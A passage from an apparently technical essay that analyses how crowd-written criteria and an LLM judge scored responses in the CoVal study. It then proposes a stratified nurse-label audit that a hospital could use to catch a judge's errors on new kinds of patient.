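Here $v_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar{r}_i$ is the criterion's average rating, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria only slightly more weight. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average adds 5 × 2 = 10 points. Participants didn't see one another's additions, so a criterion that one person added has only that person's rating, and if the rating is 10, it also adds 10 points.

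Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version, CoVal-core, with at most four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt.

The researchers then tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Each person ranked three responses to a prompt: the crowd's earlier favorite, a rewrite of it that followed some of the criteria, and a rewrite for general helpfulness. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, or 76% with the short version.

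Whether 60% is good depends on how often two participants agreed. The post shows this only as a dotted line on a chart, but the other results allow a rough estimate. Suppose the same share $p$ of people sided with the crowd on every pair. A score that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs then predicts an individual's choice with probability $0.75p + 0.25(1-p)$. If that is 61%, $p$ is 72%, and two people would agree on about 60% of pairs. If people instead split evenly on every pair where the score disagreed with the crowd, two people would agree on about 53% of all pairs. So the score probably predicted a person's choices about as well as another participant's choices would have.

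The result may not hold for other responses. On the four original responses, the scores matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs, or 58% with the short version, even though the same people had supplied the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses aren't directly comparable. In the newer set, the criteria helped least when two responses had similar scores, predicting people's choices only slightly better than chance.

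### Who decides whether a response meets a criterion

The post doesn't say who or what decided whether a response met each criterion. The validation study alone involved 420 responses with about 15 criteria each, or roughly 6,500 decisions, so a language model probably made them.

These decisions can require as much interpretation as an overall verdict. In one published example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One criterion is that the response must affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat gave the parent a script with a blank for the family's belief and a reminder to treat everyone kindly. The response received credit for this criterion in the scoring table, though a stricter reader could easily have denied it credit. Another criterion, that the response include at least three conversation starters,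 leaves far less room for disagreement.

Language models also influenced which criteria were kept. They removed those they classified as unclear or irrelevant and helped merge the rest into the short version, and people reviewed the results. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion against unrequested religious commentary and another in favor of including relevant Islamic context, but the short version has neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the models' habits can influence such choices and that the short version favors dominant views. They also published the full list, so anyone can see what the short version left out.

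The rule for combining criteria matters too. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) asked judges whether the values in a text were appropriate. Judges given only a definition were biased in one direction, and the bias reversed when they were given a rubric that failed a text for missing any one criterion. With that rubric, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 58 percentage points between appropriate and inappropriate texts.

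Criteria written by people show a lot about what people want but little about how the judge reads the criteria. A random sample of human answers measures how far the judge's verdicts are from people's, but doesn't show why they differ. It can also miss a misreading if wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out, or if the misread cases are rare. Asking nurses to mark each criterion and give an overall verdict on a sample of cases combines the two methods.

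### An audit for new kinds of case

Suppose the hospital can collect 500 nurse answers for every 100,000 patient-days. About 95,000 of those days involve familiar kinds of patient, and 5,000 involve 18 new kinds, such as heavily sedated patients or patients on a new drug. A random sample of 500 days would include only about 25 from the new kinds, or one or two of each.

The audit would instead take 22 random cases from each new kind, 396 in all, and use the remaining 104 answers on random familiar cases. By the earlier calculation, 22 cases without a disagreement are enough to support a target of 90% agreement, because a judge that is wrong about one in ten patients of some kind has a 90% chance of making at least one mistake in 22 cases.

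A kind of patient counts as new if the nurses haven't yet answered questions about it, if the candidate rewards fitted to their answers disagree about it, or if the latest version of the assistant has made it much more common. The judge's confidence doesn't affect whether a kind counts as new, because the audit is meant to catch mistakes the judge is confident about.

Before seeing the judge's verdict, a nurse marks each criterion and gives an overall verdict. A second nurse answers some of the same cases. The hospital can then tell several problems apart:

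| What the cases show | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The nurses and the judge agree | Lets the judge label this kind of patient |
| The judge marks one criterion differently from the nurses | Rewrites that criterion and tests it on new cases |
| They agree on every criterion but not on the overall verdict | Changes the weights or adds a missing criterion |
| The nurses disagree with one another | Keeps the candidate rewards open and asks the ethics committee |

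The hospital can still estimate an overall approval rate, but it must weight each group by its share of patients. Suppose the judge approves 70% of both groups, and that this rate is 3 points too high for familiar patients and 50 points too high for new ones. The corrected rates are 67% and 20%, and the overall rate is 0.95 × 67 + 0.05 × 20, or about 65%. Subtracting the average error over all 500 answers would give about 30%, because the audit includes so many new cases by design.

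The overall rate is less precise than with a purely random sample. If the judge and the nurses disagree on a tenth of familiar cases, the margin of error is about 6 points instead of 3. That loss of precision seems worth accepting, because a purely random sample could easily miss that the judge misreads sedated patients.

Another model could help pick out suspicious cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* allows this if every case on which the two versions differ keeps some minimum chance of selection, and if the system decides whether to request a human answer before receiving it. A biased or outdated model can then waste human answers but can't invalidate the result. The same conditions would work for this audit if the hospital weighted each answer by how unlikely the case was to be selected.

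The audit's main weakness is that it relies on someone noticing when a kind of patient is new. If an unnoticed kind makes up 1% of the familiar cases, the 104 random answers have only a 65% chance of including at least one such patient. A single disagreement about that patient could look like an ordinary mistake. The nurses should therefore be able to flag a patient as unlike the others, so the next audit includes 22 of that kind.
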